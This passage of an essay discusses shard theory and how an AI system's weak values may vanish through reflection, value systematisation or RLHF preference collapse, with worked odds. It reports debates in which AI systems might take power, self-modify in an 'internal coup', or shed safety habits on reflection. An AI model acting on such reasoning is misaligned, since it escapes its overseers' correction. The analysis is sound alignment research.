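A commenter on the exchange suggested a third possibility, that the robot's final values might mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to its reflective thinking, rather than give every shard some weight. Shards for doing science or gaining power would have an advantage, because they would be connected to the planning that the robot first uses to reflect. The commenter gets an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, and compared the other shards to that urge. It influences behaviour, but few people would decide on reflection that eating ice cream is a fundamental moral good. They treat the urge as a fact about themselves to plan around.

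This view resembles Nietzsche's claim that the intellect is the instrument of a drive, but it also gives a reason why some drives control the intellect and others do not. It is bad news for developers who train an AI system to behave safely, because the commenter expected many safety properties to be weak habits attached to the main part of the system's thinking. A system could have such a habit for years and still discard it the first time it examined its values.

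Another commenter replied that reflection is a context like any other, so trainers could get the robot to reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This might well connect the diamond shard to the robot's reflective thinking. But if the trainers reward only one conclusion, they have decided the outcome themselves. The robot's agreement would then be weak evidence that it had weighed its values fairly, just as a surgeon's would be if her boss had praised her every time she said she was bored with the cello.

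The handshake also requires shards that can bargain. A critic pointed out that shard theory starts with reflexes, such as going to a diamond when one is near, and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, but does not explain what happens in between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. If most shards are still as simple as thermostats when the robot starts to reflect, they cannot bargain any more than Alexander's tornado can, and the robot's planning system will have to set the terms for them. The third view then looks more likely than a negotiation, because only the shards closest to the planning system would affect those terms.

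Some people who discuss shard theory expect some shards to take over. The later discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* starts from another researcher's list of the theory's nine main theses, one of which is that agentic shards, those most capable of pursuing goals, will seize power. One participant had been making this prediction as a criticism of the theory and was confused to find it on the list. If agentic shards take over, the theory may describe a mind only until that point. Another participant thought that the theory described current language models fairly well, but that nothing in it ruled out a more intelligent system pursuing whichever goals had won a complicated competition.

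Turner's own story allows for an "internal coup", in which some shards push the robot to quickly modify itself in their favour. He suggests that the robot might guard against unwanted changes by returning to an earlier version of itself when its values drift, or by limiting how strongly any shard can influence it. These precautions could also protect a weak shard if the robot adopted them early enough, though it would do so mainly to protect its diamonds.

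Letting any part of a mind decide how much attention the other parts get also creates a problem. Suppose an AI system gives most of its thinking time to a part that designs tiny machines, and that part keeps refining details long after this has stopped being useful. The other parts can correct this only if they can change how the system allocates its time, but then each has an incentive to take control of the allocation and keep it. A rule that protects weak values has to withstand the same incentive.

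### How much a small value matters

Turner was somewhat reassured by the number of shards because, he argued, the more interests take part in the bargaining, the more likely it is that some of them are good. He would also much rather have a guaranteed tenth of the reachable universe than a one-in-five chance of all of it, so he would be content if the values he cared about got a modest share.

He did not think that losing one shard among thousands would usually be a disaster. Two people might have the same values, except that one objects to other people drinking coffee. This might inconvenience the one who likes coffee, but they would not become bitter enemies, and each could still live well in a world the other had designed.

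Wentworth disagreed. He said a taste for coffee causes little trouble because it is mostly about what one drinks oneself. He cited Yudkowsky's argument that removing only boredom from human values would lead to a dystopia, because people might be content to repeat the same pleasant experience forever.

Someone who loses her taste for coffee loses one pleasure, but more depends on her capacity for boredom, since without it she may stop looking for new music, friends or ideas. Yet boredom might have little weight in her decisions at any given moment, so a settlement that gave each value a share in proportion to its strength could do great harm by giving boredom too little. The surgeon's music may also do more for her than its weight suggests, if it makes her kinder to her junior colleagues the morning after a rehearsal.

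### When narrow values become examples of a broad one

A value can also disappear without a stronger one suppressing it. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. People do something like this when they go from caring about particular friends and neighbours to caring about everyone's welfare, as utilitarians do.

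Suppose training has made an AI tutor patient with slow readers, encouraging when pupils try hard, and unwilling to give away the ending of a story. The tutor reflects on these habits and decides that they are all ways of helping children learn. This conclusion is sensible, and the tutor can use it to decide what to do in situations its training never covered. But if a new study finds that children understand stories better when they know the ending, the tutor will start giving endings away. It won't experience any conflict, because it no longer has a separate wish to keep endings secret.

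If the tutor only ever kept endings secret to help children learn, it has corrected a mistake. But if it also valued a child's surprise for its own sake, systematising its values has deleted a minority one. The tutor could give the same explanation in either case, so telling the two apart would require looking at how it behaved before it reflected, for instance whether it kept secrets when no learning was at stake.

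Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for very capable AI systems to acquire broad, misaligned goals that give them a reason to take over. A wish to maximise learning gives the tutor a reason to act everywhere, including in schools that have not asked for its help, while a wish to be patient with the child in front of it applies only during the lesson.

A commenter pointed out that an agent can think in broad terms without coming to care about anything broader. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob but plans on the scale of whole countries may find it useful to improve the human economy. Everyone's welfare would then be only a means to helping Alice and Bob. From outside, this could look very much like systematisation until their interests diverged from everyone else's.

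Another asked why an agent would systematise its values at all, since people often follow whichever value feels stronger at the moment. One reason might be that switching between values in this way makes long plans hard to carry out. A system that spends the morning building what it will want to dismantle in the afternoon has an incentive to settle the conflict in advance. However, it could do this by giving each value its own time or place, without reducing them all to one value.

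Human experience is not very encouraging about how narrower values fare under systematisation. One participant in the discussion said that many self-described hardcore utilitarians seemed to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fought with their other parts and sometimes suppressed them, rather than a reorganised set of values. This is only an impression, but it resembles what Salamon came to suspect about Internal Double Crux. An AI system that explains its values fluently could have the same problem.

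Ngo also complained that shard theorists were neglecting the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He pictures a hierarchy in which simple habits combine into subagents, and these into larger subagents that pursue goals more consistently. His later work is on what he calls *coalitional agency*. The name suggests a better outcome for weaker drives, since a member of a coalition can have interests of its own, but a value no longer counts separately once it has become an example of another.

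### What training removes

Training can nearly eliminate a minority preference without the system reflecting on anything. AI researchers call one form of this *preference collapse*.

Suppose developers show people two replies an assistant might give the surgeon, one encouraging her to take the headship and the other to keep her Thursdays free for the quartet. Four-fifths of them prefer the first. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training language models, developers first convert such comparisons into scores. They usually assume that the odds of people preferring one reply to another equal e raised to the power of the difference between their scores, so odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a difference of ln 4, or about 1.39.

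The developers then train the assistant to give replies with high scores, while penalising it for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. If the penalty has a weight of β, the ideal result is to multiply the original probability of each reply by

e^(score/β)

and then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. An assistant that originally gave both replies equally often would end up recommending the headship with odds of 4^(1/β) to 1.

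| Weight of the penalty (β) | Odds in favour of the headship | How often the assistant recommends the quartet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 5.9% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | About one time in a million |

A fifth of the raters preferred the quartet in every row. As the penalty approaches zero, their preference disappears from what the assistant says, just as the cello gets no hours under the weighted sum when every hour counts equally.

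Even a penalty of 1 reproduces the raters' split only because the assistant started evenly divided. If it had originally recommended the headship nine times as often as the quartet, the final odds would be 36 to 1. Developers could avoid this by replacing the penalty with a suitable bonus for giving varied replies, which would make the final odds 4 to 1 whatever the starting odds. These figures describe the ideal end of training, and a real system may stop well short of it.

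Wentworth expected a similar process among an AI system's shards. If trainers kept rewarding something, he thought, the shards that matched it best would gain exponentially more weight than the others. This would also apply to consistent mistakes, such as rewarding the robot for fake diamonds that looked real to the trainers. He did not think the exponential rate was obvious, and Turner was not convinced of it.

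Preference collapse is therefore a poor guide to what reflection does. The minority in the example are people who still prefer the quartet. The developers made the assistant much less likely to produce one of two replies, and it did not compare two values of its own and choose between them. Training does limit what later reflection could protect, though. If training has removed every trace of an interest in music, even a perfectly fair handshake would give music no weight.

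### Separating reflection from training

Turner later reported finding several situational shards in a network that solves mazes. This supports the idea that training produces shards, but it can't show what happens to them under reflection, because such a network does not examine its own values.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. For example, if a model with coherent preferences prefers the headship to the quartet and the quartet to the charity concerts, it also prefers the headship to the concerts. A model could pass this test because it had found a good compromise between work and music, or because it had no interest in music at all. Training alone could also make preferences more coherent, so a rise in coherence would not by itself show that the models had reconciled conflicting drives.

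Human history is not a much better test. In the debate over Soares's objection, one commenter asked whether people stop having children as they become more intelligent and powerful, since evolution gave them a jumble of drives rather than a single wish to reproduce. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children and often spend their money on other things, including pets. The first replied that some people still choose large families despite contraception and every opportunity to do otherwise. Both are right, but education and contraception changed people's options as well as their thinking. A couple who stop at one child may want children as much as their grandparents did, but also want other things that are now available.

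Language models allow a cleaner comparison. Developers normally leave a model's weights, the numbers adjusted by training, unchanged during a conversation. Suppose a model spends an hour examining its values and concludes that it no longer cares about keeping the endings of stories secret. In a new conversation with no record of the old one, it will have the same inclination as before. Its reflection has at most suppressed the value for an hour, without deleting it.

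The conclusion could last longer if the model saved it in notes that it reads at the start of each conversation. The notes would work like a resolution the surgeon tapes to her fridge, and removing them would show whether the model still had the old inclination. The value could disappear for good if developers trained the next version of the model on the conclusion. Training would then remove the value, although the model's reflection had determined which one to remove.

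An experimenter could use this to run a version of the test with two buttons. She would make many copies of a model that has a strong value and a weak one, and ask some of them to decide which of their values to keep. Some of these would decide during a task that activates the strong value, some during a task that activates the weak one, and some after hearing the arguments in a different order. As a control, the remaining copies would write about something unrelated for the same length of time. She would then give every copy an opportunity to act on the weak value. If the only copies that acted on it were those that had reflected while it was active, the context would have determined the outcome, whatever reasons the copies gave.

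She could also read the models' written reasoning to find where the weak value dropped out. No one can do this with the surgeon, but written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its decisions. The copies might also overrate whatever was easiest to put into words, as the women who explained their taste in posters seem to have done.
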